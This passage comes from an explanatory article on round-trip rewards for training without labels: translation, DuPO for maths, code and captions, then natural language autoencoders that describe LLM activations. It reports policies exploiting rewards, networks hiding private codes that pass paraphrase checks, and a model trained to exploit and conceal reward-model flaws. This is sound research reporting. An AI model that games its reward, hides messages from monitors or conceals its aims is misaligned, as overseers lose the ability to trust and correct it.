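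The developer has to decide which direction to train. Rewarding the forward output trains the policy to write text that is easy to turn back into the input, while rewarding the reconstruction trains it to recover the original from whatever it receives, including poor translations.

Another decision is whether to freeze the reverse model. A frozen reverse model can't learn a private code, but its weaknesses limit the whole procedure. In an example from She et al., a correct German translation of "the quick brown fox" loses reward if the reverse model turns "schnelle" into "fast" instead of "quick". A reverse model that keeps learning may stop making this mistake, but it may also adapt to the policy's errors.

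The similarity function depends on the task. Exact comparison works for numbers and unit tests for code, but sentences need a score that allows for different wording. The developer also sets the strength of the KL penalty, which determines how much extra reward it takes to move the policy away from the original model.

### English into Aymara and back

*Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Fikri, 2026) applies this method to six languages, including Central Aymara, from the Andes, and the West African languages Wolof and Dyula. The paper starts with two sizes of NLLB, a translation model that covers about 200 languages, and trains them on 6,000 English sentences without their translations.

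For each English sentence, the model samples K = 4 translations and translates each one back four times, which gives 16 reconstructions. Attia and Fikri sample at a high temperature (1.8), which makes the candidates more varied. They apply the update to the second step, the translation back into English. One network handles both directions, which is presumably why translation out of English improves too.

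The reward is chrF++, which compares short runs of characters and words:

chrF++ = (1 + b²) · P · R / (b² · P + R)

P is the share of the reconstruction's runs that occur in the original, R is the share of the original's runs that occur in the reconstruction, and b sets the relative weight of R, usually at 2. Unlike BLEU, chrF++ gives partial credit for "cookie" when the original has "cookies". The KL penalty has a β of 0.04. Attia and Fikri update the reference model every 16 steps, so the penalty slows the policy's drift but doesn't keep it close to the original NLLB.

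The table gives chrF++ scores, out of 100, for translations of English test sentences that also have human translations. The back-translation columns show results for the standard method, which starts from real sentences in the other language.

| Language | 600M model before | After round-trip reward | After back-translation | 1.3B model before | After round-trip reward | After back-translation |
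|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Aymara | 24.38 | 28.13 | 27.34 | 26.01 | 28.73 | 28.61 |
| Wolof | 20.73 | 23.96 | 23.57 | 24.73 | 26.66 | 26.35 |
| Dyula | 18.03 | 22.50 | 20.13 | 18.24 | 22.97 | 20.89 |
| Friulian | 45.75 | 47.61 | 47.38 | 49.41 | 50.76 | 51.72 |
| Bhojpuri | 43.07 | 43.97 | 45.36 | 44.31 | 44.77 | 47.23 |
| Russian | 48.80 | 52.79 | 53.31 | 50.10 | 55.16 | 55.46 |

Every language improved, by an average of 3.0 points for the smaller model and 2.7 for the larger. Back-translation did about equally well overall, so the round-trip reward's main advantage is that it needs no text in the other language. The reward also beat ordinary training on the same round trips, by about 1.3 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger. But NLLB could already translate all six languages to some extent, so the experiment shows only that a round trip can improve an existing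 skill. The Dyula translations were still poor at the end.

A policy could earn this reward with nonsense that only its own reverse step can decode. To test for this, Attia and Fikri measured how probable the translations were under separate language models, each trained on one language. The translations became more probable in five of the six languages and slightly less probable in Bhojpuri. This is evidence that the policy was not producing gibberish, but a fluent translation can still have the wrong meaning.

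Two of the paper's Friulian examples show the reward's strengths and weaknesses. In the first, the trained model translated "dog treats" as "cjampanis pai cans", and the reverse step returned "the dogs' bells", which exposes the mistake. In the second, the model translated "helping them" with the suitable word "judâlis", but the reverse step turned it into "Jews", so a good translation would lose reward.

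### Recovering one hidden number

Most tasks are harder to reverse than translation. If the answer to a mathematics problem is 8, the problem could have been 3 + 5 or the atomic number of oxygen. DuPO, the method of She and colleagues, therefore asks the reverse step for only one part of the input. It splits x into a known part and an unknown part, gives the reverse step the known part along with the proposed answer, and rewards the answer according to

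r(x, y) ∝ exp(−λ · d(u, û))

where u is the hidden part, û its reconstruction, d the distance between them, and λ a number that sets how fast the reward falls with distance. For a hidden number, d is 0 if the reconstruction is right and 1 if it is wrong.

One example from She and colleagues is a geometry problem about a triangle ABC with a circumradius of 13 (the radius of the circle through its corners) and an inradius of 6 (the radius of the circle that touches all three sides from inside). The line from A to the centre of the inner circle is perpendicular to the line between the two centres, and the task is to find AB · AC. In such a triangle, the product is six times the circumradius times the inradius, or 468. The reverse question omits the 13, and the model has to work out the circumradius from the proposed answer. The correct answer gives 468 / (6 × 6) = 13, while the wrong answers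 312 and 108 give about 8.7 and 3. In their test, a model answering the reverse questions recovered the hidden numbers 69.1% of the time from 468 and never from 312 or 108.

She et al. exclude numbers that make bad reverse questions, such as subscripts and the limits in inequalities. They test the remaining questions on a sample of proposed answers and keep a question only if exactly one answer lets the model recover the hidden number. If none does, either the question is too hard for the model or no proposed answer is right. If several do, the model can probably guess the number without a correct answer. This filter needs no labels, but it also keeps a question when the one answer that works is wrong.

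Training with this reward raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 67.9% to 74.4% on four sets of competition problems, and that of a stronger 7-billion-parameter model from 77.1% to 84.4%. The filter accounts for much of the gain. On three of the sets, Qwen3-4B scored 77.2% before training, 79.3% after training without the filter and 84.7% after training with it. In a separate run on the base version of Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose about as fast with DuPO as with training on the true answers, reaching about 35% in both cases after 600 steps.

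The test sets are small, however. The AIME, an American competition, has 30 problems a year, so Qwen3-4B's rise from 70.0% to 83.3% on the 2024 test is a gain of four problems. She and her colleagues say they averaged 32 attempts per problem, but in their main comparison, every AIME score for the models they trained equals a whole number of problems, which would rarely happen with such averages. Small differences between these scores deserve little weight.

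The same check can choose among answers without any training. The model proposes several solutions, tries the reverse question eight times for each one, and keeps the solution with the highest success rate. This raised Qwen3-4B's average on two years of AIME problems from 68.4% to 77.7%, but required much more computation.

For translation, DuPO compares the whole back-translated sentence with the original. It raised a 7-billion-parameter translation model's average score across 756 language directions from 87.0 to 89.1 on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. This result is weaker evidence for training without labels because the researchers also collected 7,000 paired sentences to support the translation experiments.

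DuPO checks whether a final answer fits the numbers in the problem, so it can't detect faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. A proof often has no number that the method could hide and try to recover. For creative writing, She and colleagues suggest hiding an instruction about theme, style or tone and having the reverse step recover it from the text, but they leave this for future work. Even if this worked, it would reward a recognisably sad story regardless of its quality.

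### Code, formal mathematics and captions

Researchers can also use round trips to evaluate a model on code without training it. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) had a model describe a piece of code in words. They removed the code from its file, put the description in its place and had the same model write the missing part. The new code passed if it satisfied the unit tests, short programs that check that it behaves as the project's developers expect. Across seven models, the pass rate correlated at 0.96 with the usual score on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems.

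The surrounding file often makes the missing code easy to guess. Allamanis and colleagues therefore measured the pass rate with the description replaced by the uninformative note "TODO: Implement." and subtracted it from the pass rate with the description, calling the difference the lift. A DeepSeek coding model passed 40.2% of the time with its own descriptions and 9.8% without them, a lift of 30.4 points. For the weakest model, the lift was −0.2, so its descriptions didn't help. On code from real projects, the researchers also discarded pieces whose deletion had no effect on the tests, about 40% of their sample. The round trip still can't detect a change in behaviour that the tests don't cover, or a description that another model can follow but that doesn't explain the code's purpose to a person.

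Translating a math problem from English into Lean and back can test whether the formal statement matches the original. Checking that match was the step Leech and colleagues found missing for OpenAI's October manuscripts. If the Lean version has dropped a condition such as "for every prime greater than 2", the condition should also be missing when the statement is translated back into English.

But the English translated back from the code describes how the code reads, which may differ from what it means. For example, the statement "for every natural number n, subtracting 1 and then adding 1 gives n" can be translated directly into Lean as n − 1 + 1 = n, which translates back to the same English. In Lean, however, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0 and the formal statement is false for n = 0. Evaluating the formal statement for a few small numbers, including 0, reveals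 the error.

A developer can also start from existing Lean code, translate it into English and back, and have Lean check whether the two formal versions are equivalent. This avoids comparing English sentences, but the check must be restricted because any two true theorems imply each other. If Lean can use a full proof of each, "2 + 2 = 4" counts as equivalent to the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Allowing only simple rewriting steps between the two versions excludes most such cases.

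For captions, Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, turned each caption back into a picture with the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. They compared it with the original using DreamSim, a measure built to match human judgements of visual similarity. Eleven captioning models supplied the candidates, and the caption with the closer reconstruction won each comparison. With a similar procedure for generated images, this produced 866,000 comparisons. They then trained a reward model r to reproduce the choices by minimising

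−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

where σ converts the difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. The trained model is much faster than drawing a new picture for every caption. It also agreed with people more often than the raw round-trip scores did, 66.5% against 58.6% of the time on one set of detailed captions and 63.8% against 61.2% on another. Guessing would give 50%, so the raw signal is weak.

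Reconstructing an image from its caption tests only the details that the image generator can draw. A caption could give the wrong year for a photograph, or describe a forged painting as genuine, without changing the reconstruction. If a caption correctly describes seven birds but the generator draws five, the caption loses reward.

### Copying the input

The easiest way to make an output reversible is to copy the input unchanged. Allamanis and colleagues thought models trained in the usual ways were unlikely to do this, but warned that the behavior can arise naturally when developers train on the round-trip score.

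This example scores four candidate French translations of the sentence "the old man gave up smoking last year". The round-trip score is twice the number of words shared by the original and the reconstruction, divided by the total number of words in both. The other two numbers are invented, but a language identifier and a French language model could supply similar ones.

| Candidate | Reconstruction | Round-trip score | Probability of being French | Fluency | Score × French | Score × French × fluency |
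|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the old man gave up smoking last year | the old man gave up smoking last year | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| le vieil homme a donné en haut fumer l'an dernier | the old man gave up smoking last year | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| le vieil homme a arrêté de fumer l'an dernier | the old man stopped smoking last year | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
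| le chat dort sur le canapé | the cat sleeps on the sofa | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

On the round trip alone, the copy scores 1.00 and the good translation 0.80. Multiplying each score by the probability that the text is French lowers the copy to 0.01 and the good translation to 0.79. The second candidate translates "gave up" word by word into French that makes no sense. It passes the language check, but the fluency score removes it. Neither check could replace the round trip, because the sentence about the cat is good French and would pass both.

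A KL penalty may or may not prevent copying. Say the reference model makes the good translation 100 times as probable as the copy. Under the objective with a KL penalty, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies the copy's relative odds by exp(0.2/β). With β at 0.1 the factor is 7.4, and the good translation stays about 14 times as probable. With β at 0.04 the factor is 148, and the copy becomes the more probable of the two. (GRPO rescales the rewards, so its exact figures would differ.)

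The checks should allow for words that belong in both languages. A human Wolof translation in Attia and Fikri's data keeps "arthritis", "ankylosing" and "Bechterew", so a ban on shared words would penalise correct medical translations. For code, Allamanis and colleagues limited descriptions to 128 characters. The missing code in their real projects was 32 to 384 characters long, so the limit prevented descriptions from copying the longer pieces in full, but not the shorter ones. DuPO restricts the message further by passing only the final answer to the reverse question, so any mention of the hidden number in the working is not passed on.

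### Similar words, different meanings

Word overlap is a poor measure of meaning. If "the medicine is not safe for children" is reconstructed as "the medicine is now safe for children", six of the seven words match and the score is 0.86. The reconstruction "children should not take this medicine" keeps the warning but scores only 0.46.

Real data has the same problem. In one example from She and colleagues, a translation about the decline of Greek came back as an English paraphrase with nearly the same meaning and scored 16 on BLEU, while a more literal version scored 82. Training on this score therefore favours literal translation. When Allamanis and colleagues tested round trips on code edits, a small Gemini model scored 72 on BLEU but reproduced the exact edit only 5% of the time. An edit leaves most of the code unchanged, so even a model that changes nothing gets a high BLEU score.

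A policy can exploit a learned measure of meaning when it is used as the reward. Attia and Fikri tried BLEURT, a neural network trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. In training on Central Aymara, the BLEURT scores of the reconstructions rose while the quality of the Aymara translations collapsed, because the policy had learned to produce sentences that BLEURT scored too highly. Among the simpler rewards, chrF++ brought an average gain of 2.5 points, compared with 1.6 for BLEU.

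It is safer to keep a simple score as the reward and add exact checks on the details that matter most, such as numbers, names and negations. The developer can use a learned measure only for monitoring. If that measure falls while the reward rises, the model has probably begun to exploit the reward.

### Errors that cancel on the way back

Some mistakes go undetected even when the comparison is perfect, because the reverse step undoes them. The red–blue swap is the simplest case, but the same thing can happen in mathematics. Suppose a model solves the triangle problem with a factor of four instead of six and answers 4 × 13 × 6 = 312. If it uses the same wrong formula in reverse, it gets 312 / (4 × 6) = 13 and earns the full reward. If it had done so every time, 312 would have earned a higher average reward than the correct answer, which led back to the hidden numbers only 69.1% of the time.

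Running the reverse step with a different model helps if that model doesn't make the same error. Freezing the reverse model also helps, because it can't pick up errors that the policy develops during training, but any errors the two already share will remain. A direct test is better where one exists. For the triangle, a computer can construct an example with the stated radii and measure the sides. In translation, testing a few sentences with known meanings can reveal a swap that thousands of round trips would miss.

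### Information hidden in the output

An output can also look right to a person while carrying a second message that only the reverse model can decode. The classic example comes from CycleGAN, which learns to convert images between two styles from unpaired examples. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and another did the reverse. The training objective required the images to look realistic and the round trip to reproduce the original image accurately.

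The reconstructed photographs contained details that the maps did not visibly show. For example, one original photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as plain grey, but the dots reappeared in the reconstruction. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of the maps, they found faint variation in areas that had looked empty.

They then added noise to the maps. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too small to see, changed the reconstruction almost as much as any larger amount did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, spread over neighbouring pixels, had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the fine variation, not in the visible map.

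This happened because many photographs fit the same map, which doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. A map without hidden information isn't enough to reconstruct the photograph perfectly, but the networks were trained to do so. Both networks contributed to the solution. Chu and colleagues showed that they could make the second network produce almost any photograph by adding a faint signal to an arbitrary map, and that the signal it needed became weaker as training went on. Freezing the second network would stop it from becoming more sensitive to such signals, but the first network could still exploit its existing sensitivity.

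Text can hide information similarly. If a translation has 20 places where either of two synonyms would do, the choices can encode 2²⁰, or about a million, different messages without looking odd. Natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activations in words, carry the same risk. An independent model can paraphrase the output before the reverse step, as a counterpart to JPEG compression. The score should drop only a little if the translation conveys the meaning without a hidden code, but a code that depends on exact word choice should lose most of its score. The paraphrase may also remove real nuances, so the size of the drop is more informative than the score.

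Chu and colleagues suggested providing a separate place for the extra information, for example a fourth channel alongside the map's three colour channels. Training would then reward the first network less for hiding roof colours in the visible image. DuPO's split of the input has a similar effect, since the reverse step already has the rest of the problem and the answer doesn't need to include it.

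## Describing a model's internal activations in words by reconstruction

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a vector of several thousand numbers, called an activation, for every token. Activations affect what the model writes next and may hold information that never appears in its output, such as a prediction that the conversation is a safety test. Nobody knows the correct English description of an activation, so there are no labels for training a system to produce one. This is much like Christiano's Klingon problem, with activations as the foreign language.

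In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced a system that describes an activation in English and then rebuilds the activation from the description, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a more compact code, which in a natural language autoencoder is ordinary text.

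### Two models with a text between them

The system uses three copies of one language model. The target model stays frozen and supplies the activations, in most experiments from a layer two-thirds of the way through. The verbalizer turns an activation into an explanation of four or five short passages. Its prompt is an instruction to describe a vector, with the activation in place of one token. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It takes the explanation as input and outputs an estimate of the activation.

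Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the estimate:

L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

Here h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is an explanation sampled from the verbalizer, and R is the reconstructor. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that answering with h̄ every time gives an average error of 0.50, and the reconstructions have an average error of 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a system that ignores its input and always returns the average scores 0.

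The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, with explanations as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because the error cannot be backpropagated through its choice of words. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction error more likely. For the open models, the researchers used GRPO, which scores each output relative to the others in its group. Both models update on every batch, so the reconstructor can adapt to how the verbalizer writes.

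### Where the English comes from

The loss can be low even if the explanations are false or aren't in English. As with the translator that swapped red and blue, the verbalizer could apply any reversible code to everything it writes, and the reconstructor could undo it. The loss would be the same.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this in early experiments, where some runs produced garbled text while the FVE went up. They therefore first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic language model. Claude read snippets of text cut off at random points and listed the four or five features that a language model would probably use to predict the next token. For a snippet about Korean history that ended at "Annals of the Jos", Claude noted that the dynasty's name had to be completed. The verbalizer learned to produce each summary from the activation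 at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learned the reverse.

These summaries are pseudo-labels. Claude saw the text but not the activation, so it could only guess what the target model had taken from the text.

The warm start gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps added roughly the same amount. Raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 on Gemma-3-27B, an open model, took a day and a half on sixteen H100 chips.

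During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving away from its warm-started version. So if a true and a false sentence help the reconstructor equally, the verbalizer's choice between them depends on the warm-start summaries, not on the reconstruction objective.

### What people have learned from the explanations

A better reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean a more useful explanation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also scored the explanations on five tasks with known answers. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, although some gains were small, such as Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tasks are useful for comparing stages of training but don't show that solving them requires activations.

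Researchers have also used the explanations to form hypotheses that they could confirm in other ways. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one such conversation, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the user's message reached the word "vodka". The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language.

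Another test edits an explanation and observes whether the model's behaviour changes. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned "rabbit" as the likely rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, along with related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation:

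h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = R(edited) − R(original)

When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". Only about half the attempts succeeded, and some produced muddled lines about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

"Mouse" was in the edited text, so the edit may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt described a reward for even numbers, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation made odd answers more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures what the model believes about the reward. They also report that the behaviour is brittle and doesn't seem to occur through the model's public interface.

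*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), a philosophical reply, offers a weaker reading of the result. The added vector carries the change of wording, and the model could be reacting as if its prompt had announced a penalty for even numbers. On this reading, the result shows that the altered state influences the choice but leaves open whether that state is a belief. Steering also mainly tests the reconstructor, which turns text into activations. A good reconstructor could steer the model even if most of what the verbalizer wrote was false.

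The auditing test is closer to practical use. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit, and to hide that it was exploiting, supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score outputs during training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because a fictitious study in its training data claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An AI agent then had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), when agents had no access to the training data, they succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% of the time without them.

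That is a real but narrow advantage on a hard task. The explanations didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. They also helped agents that could search all of the training data. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, which included the fictitious study, searching worked well by itself and the explanations added nothing. Explanations from a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while those from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only the individual habits.

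Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model has but does not report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a piece of old prose and the native language of an essay's author. They gave it either the document or only explanations of some of its activations from that document. It was more accurate with the explanations under almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. The explanations evidently bring out something that a direct question does not, although Claude Opus 4.8, reading the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either.

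The method can also compare two models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses it to describe how training a model to conceal a secret word changes the model's activations. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the test models. The method did worse than the best existing methods at detecting a model that narrow training had made broadly misaligned.

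### Chalnev's version and the difference between identifying and describing

Slava Chalnev independently developed almost the same method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. He used the middle layer of Qwen3-8B and measured reconstruction by cosine similarity. He first trained the model on about 50,000 examples of answering questions about activations and predicting the surrounding tokens. Then, in 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model wrote four descriptions of each activation, and training favoured those that produced the closest reconstructions.

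In 95.7% of cases, the reconstruction from a description was nearer to the correct activation than to any other in a pool of 1,000. But the details in the descriptions were often wrong. In a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description of the activation at "She" was about Sarah giving away marbles. The verbalizer, which Chalnev calls the decoder, had kept a female character handing over countable objects and changed the rest.

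Chalnev compared the descriptions with linear probes, small classifiers that predict a property directly from an activation. Probes normally need labels, though one kind can learn from contradictory statements instead. A probe identified a text's sentiment 88.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a language model that read the description. After prompts such as "4 * 7 = ", the decoder never got a two-digit answer right, while a probe found the first digit every time. The activation therefore contained at least part of the answer, but the description left it out. A probe is the better choice when the question is known in advance and labels are available.

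He also explains that the objective leads to this because it rewards any text that puts the reconstructor into a similar state, and the original prompt does so most reliably. A decoder that guesses the context can also work out an answer itself, so a correct answer in its description may not have come from the activation. The same problem may affect Bazzani and Mossing's experiment.

Šekrst and Geld make the general point that a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. Similarly, a postcode and house number are enough to find a house but contain no information about how many rooms it has.

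### How many of the claims are true

Although nobody can check a claim about what a model is thinking, it is easy to check claims about the text it has read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract such claims from explanations of Opus 4.6's activations and judge each one against the text. The text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of those naming an entity and 24% of those about specific details. False claims were usually related to the subject. For example, the explanation for a passage on Korean historical records named a real source that the passage never mentions.

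The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training while reconstruction improved. This suggests that false claims did not make reconstruction much worse, since training should otherwise have removed them. The researchers measured this more directly by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to check any single claim. Repetition was more useful, since claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. The researchers advise users to read for themes and repeated claims, and to confirm anything important by another method.

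Later studies of released systems for Qwen2.5-7B found an even weaker connection. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time, and checked whether reconstruction got worse. The replacement made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would still be only about 7%.

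Many of the details in a verbalizer's description may not be in the activation. Dingeto's probes were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic. If the activation lacks details, a verbalizer that writes in a detailed style has to invent them, and the objective barely penalises this.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor to choose between two explanations of an activation. It chose the activation's own explanation over a different activation's in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, such as "trademark" changed to "copyright", it chose the original only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points. Guessing would give 50%. The false claims increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by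 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

A weakness of this test is that Denamganaï assumes the system's original explanation is true, although other studies have found that most specific claims are not. Some comparisons may therefore be between two false claims, which would push the result towards 50%. The result is still evidence that the reconstructor is not a reliable fact-checker.

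Claims about the model's thoughts can only be tested indirectly. Anthropic reports that on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, explanations suggested the model was aware of being tested, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate tended to fall when researchers made test prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell when they steered the model towards or away from this awareness. As Šekrst and Geld object, a state that only recorded how artificial the prompt was would change in the same way.

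### Testing for hidden codes

The reconstructor learns alongside the verbalizer, so the two could develop a private code, as CycleGAN's networks did when they hid details of aerial photographs in the maps they generated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their passages or translating them into French before reconstruction. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. If the two had relied on a code that depended on exact wording or passage order, these changes would have lowered the FVE much more.

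Denamganaï's results on Qwen2.5-7B were similar. The median paraphrase moved the reconstruction by 2.1%, on a scale where 0% is no change and 100% is the distance to the reconstruction from another activation's description. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%, but that is weak evidence of a code because ordinary English also depends on word order. About 5% of the paraphrases moved the reconstruction by more than 25%, and reading them did not reveal why. The paraphrasing model is from the same family as the verbalizer, so it may share some of the verbalizer's conventions.

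These tests cannot detect a code made of false statements. Suppose a verbalizer writes "mirror" whenever a story contains a lamp, and the reconstructor has learned to interpret "mirror" as "lamp". A paraphrase or French translation of the explanation still mentions a mirror, so the reconstructor can recover the lamp, and the false explanation passes every test.

Dingeto found codes of this kind in an artificial setting, where small models processed stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so the true content of each activation was known exactly. All five standard training runs produced false wording that the reconstruction depended on. He exposed the codes by switching to a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output. The coded claims mattered to the reconstruction 53% to 89% of the time with the original reconstructor and 8% to 23% with the independent one, while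 true claims continued to matter.

He did not find such codes in the released Qwen system. But the swap is a better test than paraphrasing, and anyone training a natural language autoencoder should run both. The swap requires a reconstructor trained on descriptions from another source. True descriptions were available in the artificial setting, but for a real model the obvious source is a set of summaries like Claude's, whose accuracy is uncertain.

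### Starting from false descriptions

An August 2026 experiment shows how much depends on those summaries. Researchers trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code and varied what Claude wrote for the warm start.

Irrelevant material disappeared quickly. When every summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, reinforcement learning removed the sentence within the first 100 of about 780 steps. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned the city after 200 steps. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and words that are the same for every activation use up tokens without helping the reconstructor.

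The researchers also asked Claude to write descriptions that were related to the text but false. For instance, it described an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop as tracing the craft to fishing villages in 14th-century Portugal. At first, a reconstructor that read these false descriptions reached an FVE of only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for ordinary summaries. By the end of reinforcement learning, the complete system that had started from false descriptions reached 0.68, and the one that had started from ordinary summaries reached 0.70.

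The explanations had hardly become more accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 checked them against 1,000 new texts and judged only 0.7% of the claims from the falsely started system plausible, meaning that they fit the text, up from 0.08%. In the normal run, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%. The KL penalty alone would have kept this share steady, so the fall suggests that training produced inaccurate wording that worked slightly better for the reconstructor.

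The researchers proposed two possible reasons for the high scores. One is that a few true words may be enough to score well. Claude almost always quoted the last token correctly, even when it invented everything else. Earlier work had found that the final passage of an explanation, which deals with that token, matters far more to the reconstruction than the other passages. A system that started from only the final passages of ordinary summaries reached 0.67.

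The false claims may also carry information. A text on Latin American textiles and a text on baking lead to different false claims, and a reconstructor can learn which claims go with which texts. The claims would then be a code, like the mirror and the lamp. Both accounts could be true, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. Removing the final passage from the falsely started system's explanations, or giving those explanations to an independent reconstructor, would help separate the two effects.

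In a quick follow-up, the warm start trained the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. It never learned to quote them accurately and wrote loose imitations instead. Its score was again about the same.

| Text used for the warm start | FVE at the end | Resulting explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's ordinary summaries | 0.70 | Roughly on topic, 7.6% of claims plausible |
| False descriptions | 0.68 | 0.7% of claims plausible |
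| Final passage of the ordinary summaries | 0.67 | Comments on the last token |
| Last 64 tokens of the text | 0.67 | Imitations of the original passage |

The reconstructor in the follow-up scored 0.81 when given the exact 64 tokens as input, higher than any of the trained systems. By this measure, the best explanation is a copy of the text, which gives a reader no new information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limited copying by keeping explanations under 500 tokens and taking activations from longer texts, but their verbalizers still quoted some sentences word for word.

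The 7.6% figure cannot be assumed to hold for Anthropic's own systems, because Qwen2.5-7B is small and dated, and the August researchers trained on 20,000 documents rather than the standard 100,000. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had a much higher share of supported claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61. That comparison involves different models and judges, but it doesn't support using FVE as a measure of truth. Nobody has published the false-start experiment on a model the size of Opus 4.6.

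### Rewarding accuracy as well

The most direct remedy is to check the verifiable claims. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each explanation with the text and several sampled continuations of it, then score the explanation's accuracy from 1 to 9. They added this score to the reconstruction reward for the last 50 of 550 training steps. The share of accurate claims rose substantially and most other abilities were unaffected, but the explanations became less sensitive to concepts the researchers injected into the activations.

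Using the accuracy reward from the start worked badly. For example, one source text was about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary system wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The system trained with the accuracy reward throughout described an "academic event or presentation announcement", probably at a university, which is harder to fault but much less informative.

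A smaller experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, rewarded exact matches with the source text. This reduced false names without losing the information needed for reconstruction, but the experiment covered only that model.

Dingeto changes the target model instead. During its training, he adds small predictors that keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the artificial setting, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, verbalizers stated the facts correctly 44% to 46% of the time, but almost never did so in the control. The developer has to choose the facts in advance, and a model that is already in use would need further training.

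Stopping training earlier may also help. In Bazzani and Mossing's runs, every score improved sharply over the first 100 steps. After that, the explanations kept getting better at revealing a secret word but got worse at naming the method behind a mathematical answer and at dating old prose. The reconstruction reward kept rising, so a developer would need test questions with known answers to detect the decline.

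Such questions are easiest to write when they are about the text. The judge in the accuracy reward did not credit or penalize claims about the author's intentions or the model's inner state, because it could not check them. An auditor who wants to know whether a model suspects a test therefore has to rely on claims that neither reward corrects.

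## Rewarding the majority answer or the model's own confidence

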